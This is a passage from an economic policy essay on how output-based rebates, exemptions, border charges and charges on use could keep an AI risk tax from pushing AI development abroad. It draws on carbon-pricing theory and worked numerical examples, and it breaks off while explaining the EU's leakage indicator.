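# Output-based rebates and exemptions against relocation under an AI risk tax

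## Taxing AI risk in one country, and why activity may move

An AI risk tax (or levy) is a charge meant to make AI developers pay for the expected harm their systems impose on other people. If only one country adopts one, the taxed activity may shrink there and grow abroad, leaving the world about as exposed to harm as before. Carbon pricing raises the same problem, and governments that priced carbon tried to keep industry from moving abroad with free permits, payments tied to output, and exemptions for firms that compete with untaxed foreign firms. Whether the same measures could work for AI depends on the tax's purpose and what is taxed.

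### Externalities and corrective taxes

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on uncompensated third parties and market prices do not reflect it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a general survey, traces the idea to Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 gave factory smoke as an example. The factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the harm the smoke does to neighbours, and so burns more coal than would be worthwhile if the price of coal included that harm.

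A corrective (or Pigouvian) tax charges a business for the harm it does to others. Ideally the rate equals the marginal external cost, meaning the harm to others from one more unit of the activity. Suppose another tonne of output earns a factory $50, but the smoke does $70 of damage. Untaxed, the factory makes the tonne and society is $20 worse off. With a $70 charge on the smoke, the factory doesn't make the tonne unless it can buy a filter for $30 that removes the smoke entirely. It then still earns $20 and harms nobody. A $70 charge on each tonne of output would give the factory no reason to buy the filter, because the filter would not lower its tax.

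An AI developer may train a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or one that its operators cannot reliably control. The developer collects the profits, while most of the expected harm (the chance of disaster multiplied by the damage) falls on everyone else. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk as an externality because firms do not consider its costs when making decisions about scaling and release. They also count the public's fear of catastrophe as a cost, but this fear is a weaker reason for a tax because a developer could calm it without reducing the danger.

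Setting the rate for a tax on AI risk is much harder than setting one for a tax on smoke. A one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster amounts to $10 million of expected harm. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the right charge is $100 million, and nobody can currently say with confidence which estimate is closer. Faivre and Cen concede that such estimates are speculative.

### What the tax could fall on

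No instrument measures expected harm, so a legislature has to tax something it can count, called the tax base, and hope that the danger rises and falls with it. Most of the discussion concerns four possible tax bases.

**Training compute** is the amount of calculation used to create a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Of the four, it is closest to the point where dangerous new abilities arise, and a tax on it applies before a model is released. That matters if, as Faivre and Cen argue, some harms from powerful models are irreversible after release. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both used compute thresholds as a rough proxy for capability and risk. But Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that the base of a compute tax shrinks as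 training grows more efficient, so a developer who reaches the same ability with half the compute pays half the tax on the same danger. If safety work itself uses training compute, developers who do more of it also pay more tax.

**Tokens** are the units of text, roughly a short word or part of one, in which companies meter AI use. Irwin and colleagues favour a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At 10%, the government would collect ten cents on each dollar of tokens sold. The surcharge suits harms that grow with use, because it taxes inference, the computation that runs a finished model for its users. It doesn't cover training or companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, and Irwin and colleagues treat the latter gap as an open research problem. Counting tokens is also contentious. Each AI company defines its own, so the same prompt can yield different totals on different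 models, as Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) warn in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*. Nor would the surcharge vary with risk, so a thousand tokens of holiday advice would bear the same tax as a thousand tokens of help with a pathogen.

Revenue is easier to audit, and a charge on it falls mainly on large firms. But it is a poor measure of risk, because a developer can train a dangerous model, use it only in-house or give it away, and owe nothing. Faivre and Cen similarly point out that taxes on excess profits reach the firms that gain most from very large models but put no price on any particular harm.

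**Data-centre electricity** is an attractive tax base because utilities already meter it and it covers both training and inference. But it also covers much computing unrelated to AI, and more efficient chips would cut the tax bill without making the model any less dangerous. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity, carbon emissions and FLOPs as possible bases for a Pigouvian tax on AI, but that tax is meant to penalise inefficiency rather than risk.

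None of the four taxes falls merely because a developer trains the same model more safely. Like a tax on the factory's coal or output, they give nobody a reason to buy the filter. A tax that rewarded safer training would need some measure of risk intensity (the taxed risk per unit of output), which is the counterpart of emissions per tonne of steel. Faivre and Cen come closest, proposing a lower tax on systems that do well on specified safety tests. They add that firms might pass the tests without changing the underlying risk much.

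### AI taxes in late 2026

Proposals to tax AI multiplied during 2026, though few of them concern risk in this sense. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) described countries eager to tax the technology but still unable to define what they would be taxing. In July, Faivre and Cen gave three reasons for an AI tax: to correct harm, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. They declined to recommend one design. In October, Brookings published a review by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), which sets out options for American local, state and federal governments. Ramzanali wants taxes to make companies pay their fair share, cover the costs that data centres impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative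 investment, and check concentrated power. The options run from data-centre water fees to a robotaxi tax and public ownership, but none of the 34 headings is a charge on the danger a model poses.

The most developed token tax is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in the US House on 6 August. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In practice, the tax would therefore be a revenue tax unless a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue.

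The rates apply while unemployment is at 5% or below and increase as unemployment rises, and the money would fund public jobs. The rule for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has the same purpose. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, the company deploying such a model would pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that deployed one recklessly without cutting its payroll would owe nothing under that rule.

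Other bills have similar aims. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Senator Ron Wyden's draft tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators and Representative Andrea Salinas's bill to charge data centres above one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, proposes a one-time levy of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. It sounds closer to a risk tax because it describes the levy as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". The shares might give the public some influence over these companies, but a one-time levy would not add a charge to future training runs.

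Virginia has gone further and enacted a tax. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until July 2028. The governor said the industry should pay its fair share and not drive up families' costs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* adds that the state intends to raise $600 million a year and will return anything above that to operators pro rata. The tax reaches that ceiling at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Above that level, the industry as a whole pays no more tax for using more electricity, so the ceiling makes sense for meeting a budget target but is poorly suited to discouraging an activity.

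Gordon and Patel explain why slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money has probably not slowed AI much. The two purposes can even require opposite choices of what to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how governments should raise revenue as AI displaces labour. They classify a compute tax as a tax on capital and a token tax as a tax on consumption. They prefer the token tax while people remain the main consumers, and advise governments to exempt AI development to avoid discouraging investment. But a government taxing AI to reduce catastrophic risk would want to tax development first.

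No government appears to have enacted an AI risk tax. Virginia's levy addresses a real externality, the pressure that data centres put on electricity costs, but it does not depend on what the computers are training. Forecasts of how rebates would work alongside an AI risk tax therefore have to rest on economic theory and the record of carbon pricing.

### Leakage

Leakage is the part of a domestic reduction in a harmful activity that growth of the same activity abroad undoes. The leakage rate expresses it as a fraction:

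leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the tax ÷ reduction at home

Suppose developers in the taxing country do 100 units of risky training a year, and each unit carries one unit of expected harm. The tax cuts that to 80. In response, foreign developers pick up some of the lost business and do 12 more units. The leakage rate is 12/20, or 60%, and expected harm worldwide falls by 8 units instead of 20.

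That calculation assumes equal care on both sides of the border. If each foreign unit carries 1.5 units of harm, the extra 12 units add 18 units of harm, and leakage measured in harm is 90%. If each carries two, leakage reaches 120% and the tax increases total harm. The leakage rate for AI should therefore measure risk, not only compute.

A reduction in expected harm at home is not always offset by an increase abroad. If home developers keep training 100 units but lower the expected harm per unit from 1 to 0.8, expected harm also falls by 20. Foreign rivals then gain business only to the extent that safer methods and the remaining tax raise costs at home.

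Activity can move abroad even if no laboratory closes. A developer can rent computing power in another country for its next training run, an investor can put a new data centre there, or a foreign rival can undercut the taxed firm. Faivre and Cen use "leakage" more broadly, to include shifting reported profits and the ownership of intellectual property to low-tax jurisdictions. Those shifts reduce tax revenue but leave the training and its danger in the same country.

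American politicians and analysts already warn that AI activity could move abroad. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that if you tax AI, "it goes elsewhere", and he named China (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Leddy cites Tax Foundation authors who fear that ending tax breaks for data centres would drive investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns that blocking data centres would send the business abroad, but he expects American demand to get them built without subsidies. Both of his claims can be true, since a ban is very different from a lost subsidy. Together they suggest that relocation is not automatic and depends partly on the size of the charge.

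The risk of relocation also depends on what is taxed. Irwin and colleagues recommend taxing tokens where the customer is, so that a company gains nothing by moving its servers. A company could avoid a charge on domestic training by training abroad. This is a difficult tradeoff for a risk tax, because training is easier to move than use but more closely tied to the danger.

How much leakage matters depends on where the harm falls. If a tax pushes a data centre out of a district short of water, the district's residents get their water back, though the centre's new neighbours may suffer. But an engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system can do catastrophic damage far from the country that trained the model, so the taxing country benefits only from the fall in worldwide risk. In the first example above, that risk falls by 8 units, whereas a purely local harm would have fallen by 20 for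 the country's residents. The country also gives up some of its industry, and perhaps its inspectors' access to the developers who left.

Governments have four main responses:

- A border charge makes imports pay the tax that domestic producers pay, sometimes with relief for exports.
- An output-based rebate pays taxed firms a set amount for each unit they produce at home.
- An exemption releases a firm or activity from all or part of the tax, usually on grounds of trade exposure, meaning how far it competes with foreign producers who do not pay.
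- Coordination between countries applies similar charges in several places at once, so that moving saves less.

Rebates and exemptions appeal to a country acting alone because it can adopt them without foreign agreement or taxes on imports. Their value for AI depends on whether they would keep AI activity from relocating, whether developers would still have a reason to train more safely once part of their tax was refunded or waived, and whether the leading developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, could capture the scheme for their own benefit.

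## How an output-based rebate changes a firm's choices

Whether a rebate cancels the effect of the tax depends on what a developer must do to receive it. If the rebate grows only with output, the developer keeps its full reward for safer training, but the tax mostly stops limiting how much it produces. Economists worked this out for pollution using a simple model.

### The profit model

Böhringer, Fischer and Rivers (2022), in *Intensity-Based Rebating of Emission Pricing Revenues*, write down the profit of a polluting firm that pays an emissions tax and receives some of the money back. With risk in place of emissions, a developer's profit is

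π = pq − c(μ)q − τμq + R

Here p is the price of a unit of output and q is the number of units sold. The developer's risk intensity is μ, and c(μ) is the cost of producing one unit at that intensity. Safer production costs more, so c rises as μ falls, and each further cut in μ costs more than the one before. The tax rate per unit of risk is τ, so the tax on one unit of output is τμ. R is the rebate.

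The developer chooses how much to produce and how safely, and is too small to affect the market price. Each extra unit sells for p, costs c(μ) to produce and adds τμ to the tax bill. Lowering intensity μ saves τ in tax per point on each unit sold, but raises the cost of producing that unit by −c′(μ) per point, the slope of the cost curve with its sign reversed. To maximise profit, the developer increases output and lowers intensity until the gain from the last step of each equals its cost.

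Consider first a lump-sum rebate. R then depends on nothing the developer now does, so it affects neither choice:

Intensity condition: −c′(μ) = τ

Price condition: p = c(μ) + τμ

Under the intensity condition, the developer buys every safety improvement that costs less than τ per point of risk. Under the price condition, buyers pay for producing each unit and for its risk. *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer 2001) derives the same two conditions for a planner who weighs the benefits to consumers against production costs and damage. So if τ equals the harm from one point of risk, the tax with a lump-sum rebate gets both choices right.

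An output-based rebate is R = τμ̄q, where μ̄ is the benchmark, a risk intensity that the government fixes in advance for every developer. Each extra unit now earns the developer τμ̄. Its own intensity, μ, appears nowhere in the rebate, so lowering it costs the developer none of the money:

Intensity condition: −c′(μ) = τ

Price condition: p = c(μ) + τ(μ − μ̄)

The intensity condition is the same as before. In the price condition, the developer recovers from buyers only the tax on the gap between its own intensity and the benchmark. A developer at the benchmark has no gap, so its price covers only production costs.

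This holds only if the developer cannot influence the benchmark. If the government refunded each developer's own bill, R would be τμq, the tax and the rebate would cancel, and the intensity condition would become −c′(μ) = 0. The tax would then give developers no reason to spend on safety. Böhringer and colleagues therefore use a benchmark that does not depend on the individual firm's intensity, though they also study intensity-based rebates, which grow as the firm gets cleaner. Under a share-based refund, the benchmark is the industry's average intensity, and Fischer shows that small firms then face the same two conditions. The result does not hold for a firm with a large market share, because it affects the average.

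### Two developers and one benchmark

Suppose the tax is $4 per risk point and the unit of output is a million tokens. (The choice of unit raises its own difficulties.) Developer A's output carries 0.5 risk points per unit, so A owes $2.00 on each. Developer B trains more carefully, so its output carries 0.3 points and it owes $1.20. The government sets the benchmark at 0.4 points and pays each developer a rebate of $4 × 0.4 = $1.60 per unit. After the rebate, A pays a net $0.40 per unit and B receives a net $0.40.

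Suppose A could lower its intensity by 0.1 points with extra safety testing that costs $0.30 per unit. Without a rebate, A's tax would fall from $2.00 to $1.60, a saving of $0.40 that would leave it $0.10 better off after paying for the testing. With the rebate, A would also save $0.40, because its net payment would fall from $0.40 to nothing. The same cut in intensity would raise B's net gain from $0.40 to $0.80. If the testing cost $0.50, neither developer would buy it, with or without the rebate.

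A developer deciding on a safety measure compares the cost of the measure with the change in its tax bill, and that change is the same with or without the rebate. A therefore has the same incentive to adopt the measure as it would under the full tax, even though it pays a net $0.40 on a $2.00 bill, which makes its average payment only a fifth of the tax.

Prices are another matter. Suppose A's production costs are $6.00 per unit and B's are $6.80, because careful training is dearer. The lowest price at which each can break even is then:

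| | No tax | Tax with lump-sum rebate | Tax with output-based rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $6.00 | $8.00 | $6.40 |
| Developer B | $6.80 | $8.00 | $6.40 |

Without the tax, A undercuts B by 80 cents because it takes less care. The tax removes that advantage, and the output-based rebate does not restore it, since both developers receive the same $1.60. But the rebate does make both more competitive against other sellers. If an untaxed foreign rival sells comparable tokens for $7.00, A and B both lose their customers if the tax is paired with a lump-sum rebate, but keep them if the rebate is based on output.

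However, the rebate can also keep riskier developers in business. *The economics of carbon leakage mitigation policies*, which models free allowances in international trade, reports that they leave the incentive to cut emissions unchanged but encourage more carbon-intensive producers to enter. Similarly, a developer with production costs of $5.70 and an intensity of 0.7 has to charge $8.50 under the plain tax, so it can't compete with the $7.00 rival. The rebate lowers its price to $6.90, which lets it enter the market.

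Fischer warns that firms dirtier than the benchmark will pay to leave the scheme and cleaner firms will pay to join it. In the example, A would spend up to $0.40 per unit to leave, and an outsider like B would spend up to the same amount to join. Fischer gives real cases of both. Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, which refunds its revenue in proportion to energy output, at first applied to boilers producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours, and several plants kept boilers running at 48 or 49. When the United States phased lead out of petrol in the 1980s, refiners that used less lead than the standard could sell credits, so some producers added a little lead to unleaded petrol to make it qualify. By the end of 1985, about 600 fuel-alcohol blenders had joined a programme that regulators had designed for fewer than 200 refineries.

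A company with a small, nearly harmless model that produces a million tokens for 50 cents could collect a $1.60 rebate by generating text that nobody reads.

### Too much output when nothing leaks

If there were no foreign rivals, the fall in price from $8.00 to $6.40 would be a mistake. Suppose another million tokens from A is worth $7.00 to a customer. Producing them costs $6.00 and creates $2.00 of expected harm, so the total cost to society is $8.00. The customer wouldn't buy them at $8.00 but does at $6.40, which leaves society $1.00 worse off.

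Fischer proves that, in general, when the rebate returns all the revenue and the tax rate equals the harm, firms choose the right intensity but sell too much, so total emissions are also too high. Fischer and Fox (2011), in *The Role of Trade and Competitiveness Measures in U.S. Climate Policy*, call output-based rebating "generally a bad idea" from first principles, because the price doesn't reflect the product's harm. Buyers therefore have less reason to use less of it or look for a substitute.

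According to Fischer, how bad this is depends on how much of the reduction would have come from lower output. In this example, one average developer represents the industry. Without a tax, its intensity is 0.7 risk points per unit and its production costs are $5.80 per unit. The marginal cost of cutting intensity rises steadily from zero at 0.7 to $4 per risk point at 0.4, where production costs are $6.40 per unit. Buyers take 100 units at $8.00 and 10 more for each dollar the price falls. Each risk point does $4 of harm.

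| | Intensity | Price | Units sold | Total risk points | Loss compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.7 | $5.80 | 122 | 85.4 | $97.40 |
| Tax with lump-sum rebate | 0.4 | $8.00 | 100 | 40.0 | $0 |
| Tax with output-based rebate | 0.4 | $6.40 | 116 | 46.4 | $12.80 |

The rebate causes 16 extra sales. These sales do $25.60 of harm, while buyers value them at only $12.80 more than they cost to produce, so the net loss is $12.80. This is small compared with the loss from having no tax at all, and Fischer likewise concludes that output-based rebating can clearly be better than no policy.

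If demand were more responsive, with each dollar off the price bringing 30 extra sales instead of 10, the loss would triple to $38.40. If customers bought the same amount at any price, there would be no loss, and the rebate would work like a lump-sum payment. Fischer expects the loss to grow over time, because buyers can substitute more easily in the long run and a low price gives them less reason to do so. The loss from a rebate on tokens would therefore depend partly on how much more AI customers use when the price falls.

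To bring total risk back to 40 points while still refunding all the revenue, a government would have to raise the tax from $4 to about $4.65 per point. The developer would then cut its intensity to about 0.35. Fischer shows more generally that, for any given total reduction, an output-based rebate requires larger cuts in intensity and a higher marginal cost than a plain tax, because lower output contributes less to the reduction.

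She also works out the best rate for a government that has to refund all the revenue. In this simple model, that rate is above the harm, at about $4.57 in the example. In a model of the whole economy, it could be above or below the harm.

For AI, the additional safety effort may not be wasted. Böhringer and colleagues' discussion of welfare allows for innovations that spill over to other firms, and a method that makes one developer's models safer might well be useful to its rivals. That would be a reason to support safety work, but not to make tokens cheap.

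Applying the model to AI raises a more serious difficulty. Total risk in the model is μq, so another million tokens always adds risk, but a training run may create most of a powerful AI model's danger before the developer sells any tokens. If the taxed risk is a fixed amount per AI model, selling more tokens adds nothing to the tax bill but still earns the rebate. The price condition then becomes p = c − τμ̄. In the example, the developer would gain from another sale at any price above $4.80, although the tokens cost $6.40 to produce. With no tax on output to offset, the rebate would simply subsidize AI use.

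### How large a rebate leakage can justify

The case for the rebate depends on there being foreign output that the government can neither regulate nor tax. Bernard, Fischer and Fox (2007), in *Is there a rationale for output-based rebating of environmental levies?*, argue that if the government can tax the output of unregulated producers, it should do that and pay no rebate. If it can't, they find a rebate justified only when the regulated and unregulated producers' goods are close substitutes and have similar emissions profiles.

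The reasoning is clearest in an earlier working paper, *Is There a Rationale for Rebating Environmental Levies?* (2001). Bernard, Fischer and Vielle modelled an economy with a regulated good, an unregulated good and leisure, and calculated the best rebate as a share of the pollution tax. When the two goods were close substitutes, the best rebate was near 100%. When they were complements, it was very small, and at low levels of damage it was negative, meaning that the regulated good should bear an extra tax. In another version of the model, the best rebate was 125% to 149% of the tax with stronger substitution and 12% to 28% in the other case.

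A rebate reduces leakage by drawing buyers away from the unregulated good. Its effect therefore depends on how readily buyers would switch, which varies between uses. If they wouldn't switch anyway, the rebate just encourages consumption. A foreign chatbot may be a close substitute for a domestic one in drafting letters, but a rebate on tokens bought by a defence ministry that refuses to use foreign chatbots would prevent no leakage.

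Fischer and Fox state the resulting rule in a sentence: the best subsidy reflects the value of the emissions that an extra unit of regulated output crowds out. Fowlie and Reguant (2020), in *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets*, turn it into a formula. In the terms used here,

justified rebate per unit = harm per risk point × foreign risk intensity × foreign units displaced per extra domestic unit

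Suppose foreign developers have an intensity of 0.6, and each extra domestic unit displaces 0.3 foreign units. The justified rebate is then $4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = $0.72, well below the $1.60 that A and B receive.

The formula comes from comparing the net loss on one more domestic unit with the foreign harm it prevents. When τ equals the harm, a rebate of s puts the price below the full social cost by exactly s, so the last unit sold is worth s less to its buyer than it costs society. That unit also displaces 0.3 foreign units, each of which would have done $2.40 of harm, so it prevents $0.72 of harm. Raising the rebate therefore helps as long as s is below $0.72. At a rebate of $1.60, the last domestic unit loses $1.60 and prevents only $0.72 of harm.

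A rebate of $0.72 corresponds to a benchmark of 0.18 instead of 0.4. A would pay a net $1.28 per unit and B a net $0.48, and both would have to charge $7.28. Both would lose any customer who cares only about price to a foreign rival charging $7.00. The formula does not guarantee that the domestic industry will survive, and it implies that domestic firms should lose some business where the harm is large and displacement is low.

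The justified rebate, as a share of the average tax bill, equals the leakage rate. When the average developer sells one unit less, domestic risk falls by 0.4 points and foreign risk rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points, so the leakage rate and the rebate are both 45%. A full refund would be justified only if every point of risk removed by cutting output at home reappeared abroad.

Most estimates for carbon are well below that. *Mitigating Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer, Rosendahl and Storrøsten, 2015) puts the leakage rate in most modelling studies at 5–30%, and Fowlie and Reguant's median estimate for a carbon tax on American manufacturing is 46%. These rates are only a rough guide to the right rebate. The 5–30% range includes leakage through fuel markets, where lower demand in the taxing country makes fossil fuels cheaper elsewhere, and a rebate to manufacturers isn't meant to address that. There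 is also no equivalent estimate for AI.

The formula also depends on what the government wants and on how well it has set the tax:

- Fowlie and Reguant count foreign and domestic profits equally. The online appendix to *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets* also covers a government that cares about payments to foreign suppliers, and the rebate it would choose is larger. The extra part protects national income and has nothing to do with harm.
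- Exports raise the justified rebate, because foreign producers may also replace the sales that domestic firms lose abroad. That would matter for developers with customers all over the world. But the adjustment is an upper limit, since foreign producers may not replace every lost sale.
- If the tax is below the harm, the rebate should usually be smaller. Suppose the true harm is $5 per point but the legislature will go no higher than $4. The formula gives $0.90, from which Fowlie and Reguant would subtract the uncharged harm on a domestic unit. For the average developer that is $0.40, leaving $0.50.

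Reducing the rebate when the tax is low runs against political instinct, because a government too timid to charge for the full harm is likely to be generous with rebates too. But if safety is an investment that a developer spreads over all its output, higher sales make it more worthwhile, so the appendix restores part of the rebate in that case.

The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Governments usually decide which industries to protect based on emissions intensity and trade exposure. Fowlie and Reguant object that neither measure shows how strongly foreign output responds when domestic output falls, and that the formula requires the emissions intensity of the foreign producers. In their simulations, rebates based on the usual measures cost about as much as well-targeted ones but prevented only a fraction of the leakage.

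Yet they could not obtain good foreign figures either. For Chinese ammonia, an international database implied emissions per dollar of output about six times as high as the industry's trade association figures did, so they used American intensities in place of foreign ones. Ammonia's emissions depend on fuel and chemistry and should be easier to estimate than a foreign developer's risk intensity. A government is therefore unlikely to know whether that intensity is 0.6 or 1.2, and at 1.2 the justified rebate would be $1.44.

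### Rebates against border charges

A border charge applies directly to the foreign product. *Comparing policies to combat emissions leakage* (Fischer and Fox, 2012) compares four additions to a domestic carbon price: a charge on imports, a rebate for exports, both together (a full border adjustment), and an output-based rebate.

In the example, A and B have to charge $8.00 under the plain tax and face a foreign rival with an intensity of 0.6 and a price of $7.00. An import charge on the rival's actual risk raises its price in the home market by $2.40, to $9.40, so A and B keep their customers at home but still lose sales abroad. A rebate of $1.60 on exports lets them sell abroad at $6.40 but doesn't help them at home. A full border adjustment protects them in both markets, as does the output-based rebate, which lowers the price of their tokens to $6.40 everywhere. People at home pay $8.00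 under the border adjustment, which gives them a reason to economise, but only $6.40 under the output-based rebate.

Fischer and Fox (2009), in the working-paper version of the study, conclude that the measures cannot be ranked in general, because the effect of each depends on relative emission rates, how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods, and how much each market consumes. A country that imports a lot gains more from an import charge, while one that exports a lot gains more from an export rebate.

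None of the four is certain to reduce worldwide emissions, because each moves production home and domestic production pollutes too. In the example, an extra domestic unit at the average intensity adds 0.4 risk points at home and removes 0.18 abroad, so worldwide risk rises by 0.22 points. The $0.72 rebate passes the economist's test because buyers value the additional tokens, but it does not make the world safer than the tax alone would. For that, an extra domestic unit would have to remove more risk abroad than it adds at home, which requires a leakage rate above 100%. A government that adopted the tax to reduce the chance of catastrophe, and not to balance that chance against cheaper tokens, should find this troubling.

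In simulations for energy-intensive industries in the United States, Canada and Europe, Fischer and Fox found that the full border adjustment usually reduced emissions most. Output-based rebates for key manufacturing sectors achieved many of the same gains. The order can reverse when trade law weakens the border charge. Fischer and Fox explain in their 2011 paper that a country may have to treat all foreign producers alike and assume that they use the best available technology. If that technology had an intensity of 0.2, the import charge would be $0.80 and the foreign rival would sell at $7.80, still below A and B. The rebate would then protect domestic output better than the border charge.

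Border charges also face the measurement problem described above. Fischer and Fox note that data on individual foreign firms' emissions may be too burdensome to collect or may not exist. If customs officials use a national average instead, a foreign firm gains almost nothing by cutting its own emissions. For AI, a charge on actual risk would presumably require foreign developers to let another country's officials evaluate their models. A government can pay a rebate to domestic firms without foreign developers' cooperation, although choosing the right amount still requires estimating those developers' risk.

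### Adding a charge on use

The rebate's main defect is that it leaves the price to domestic buyers low. Böhringer, Rosendahl and Storrøsten propose a fairly simple remedy, which is to keep the tax and the rebate and add a charge on all domestic purchases of the product, wherever it comes from. The charge has to cover businesses that use the product as an input as well as final consumers.

Suppose the government pays A and B the $1.60 rebate and also collects $1.60 on every million tokens bought in the country. A and B sell for $6.40, so their domestic customers pay $8.00, the same as under the plain tax. The foreign rival's domestic customers pay $7.00 + $1.60 = $8.60. Abroad, where there is no charge, A and B still sell for $6.40 against the rival's $7.00. Domestic buyers again pay a price that includes the risk of an average unit, and A and B remain competitive in both markets. They still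 gain $4 for each point by which they lower their intensity, because neither the rebate nor the charge varies with their own intensity.

A full border adjustment that charged $1.60 on imports and returned $1.60 on exports would produce exactly these prices. Böhringer, Rosendahl and Storrøsten prove that the two policies are equivalent when the charge on use, the rebate, the import charge and the export rebate are all the same amount per unit. In an economy without trade, the rebate and the charge on use would cancel and leave only the tax.

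A charge on use is attractive largely for legal and political reasons. It applies at the same rate to domestic and foreign products, so it looks much less like a tariff than a border charge does. By 2015, no country had imposed a border charge on carbon, and India's environment minister had threatened to challenge any such charge at the World Trade Organization. The EU has since begun to phase one in. A charge on use also adds little administrative work to a scheme that already has benchmarks, since its rate is the same as the rebate per unit.

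In the 2015 model, how high the charge should be depends partly on how it shifts the prices of a country's imports and exports. Böhringer, Rosendahl and Storrøsten later argue in *Smart Hedging against Carbon Leakage* (2020) that adding the charge is optimal for a region that already gives output-based allowances. According to the abstract of the published version (2021), the optimal rate is equal in value to the rebate.

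The word "hedging" in the title refers to uncertainty about which industries are at risk of moving. The rebate prevents leakage if a product turns out to be heavily traded, and the charge cancels an unnecessary subsidy if the product turns out to be hardly traded. In the 2015 simulations, the charge was particularly valuable for products with only slight trade exposure, where the rebate had little leakage to prevent. The charge also gives some protection against lobbying, because an industry that exaggerates its exposure to get a rebate also subjects its own customers to the charge.

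That argument has some force for AI because no government has good evidence on how readily taxed AI activity would move. The charge would also have the same base as Irwin and colleagues' token surcharge, but it would have to be a fixed amount per token rather than a percentage of the price.

But it would have the same gap as that surcharge. A company running a downloaded foreign model on its own machines would pay neither the domestic developer's tax nor the charge on use. Buyers of tokens from A, B or a foreign service would then bear the $1.60, and some would have a reason to switch to the downloaded model.

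## Free allowances and rebates in carbon pricing, and what they achieved

Governments that price carbon have given heavy industry output-based rebates for years, mostly as free allowances. In the EU Emissions Trading System, the EU's carbon market, a factory must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so a free allowance is worth whatever the factory would have paid for it. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) puts free allocation since 2013 at around €255 billion and revenue at more than €270 billion. Firms have therefore received nearly half of the total value for free.

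### The allocation formula

The EU, California and Canada all use a version of the same formula:

free allocation = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is a physical quantity, such as tonnes of steel. The benchmark is measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit of output, and the assistance factor is the share of the benchmark that the government covers.

| | Benchmark | Output | Assistance factor |
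|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Average of the 10% most efficient installations | Past output, with an adjustment if recent output differs by more than 15% | 100% for sectors on the leakage list, 30% or less for others |
| California | Usually 90% of the industry's average intensity | Recent output, with a later correction | 100% for every industry, multiplied by a factor that falls with the cap |
| Canada (federal system) | The industry's average intensity | Output in the same year | Originally 80–95%, highest for the most exposed industries |

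From 2021 to 2025, the EU's benchmark for grey clinker, the burnt limestone mixture that becomes cement, was 0.693 allowances per tonne. A plant making a million tonnes of clinker a year received 693,000 free allowances. If it emitted 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, it had to buy another 107,000. At €70 each, those would cost about €7.5 million, while buying all 800,000 would cost €56 million. Cutting emissions by one tonne would save the plant €70 with or without the free allowances.

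Canada's federal Output-Based Pricing System charges a firm only for emissions above its allocation and gives it credits if it emits less. *Output-Based Rebates* (Kaufman, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the benchmark for this allocation as 0.733 tonnes of emissions per tonne of grey cement. The charge in 2020 was C$30 per tonne of emissions, so a plant emitting 0.8 tonnes per tonne of cement paid about C$2 per tonne of cement, instead of the C$24 it would have paid if all its emissions were charged.

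California originally planned to reduce assistance over time for industries with a low or medium risk of leakage. In 2017 the legislature set the assistance factor at 100% for all of them until 2030, so the state's estimate of an industry's risk no longer affected how many free allowances that industry received.

### Past emissions or current output

When the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, most governments gave out free allowances in proportion to past emissions, known as grandfathering. A fixed allocation works as a lump-sum rebate. It leaves a firm with the full incentive to cut emissions but does nothing to keep production at home. A cement maker with two kilns could shut one, sell the allowances it no longer needed, and supply its customers with imported clinker. Firms also made windfall profits from the free allowances.

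Governments withdrew free allowances from plants that closed, which gave owners a reason to keep a plant open but not to produce more than the rules required. Recalculating allocations from newer emissions data weakened the incentive to cut emissions, because a firm that had reduced its emissions would receive fewer allowances in the next round.

The EU solved the second problem in 2013 by basing most industrial allocations on benchmarks. Since 2021 it has also adjusted a plant's allocation when the plant's two-year average output moves more than 15% from the earlier level. Within that band, an extra tonne of output earns the plant no more allowances. The EU's system is therefore between a lump-sum and an output-based rebate, while California's and Canada's are closer to the rebate in the profit model.

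The EU and California also cap total emissions. If the cap is binding, the extra output that a rebate encourages raises the price of allowances but not total emissions. An AI risk tax would have no such cap unless the government added one.

### Which industries qualify

The EU decides which sectors belong on its leakage list by multiplying two numbers:

leakage indicator = trade intensity × emission intensity

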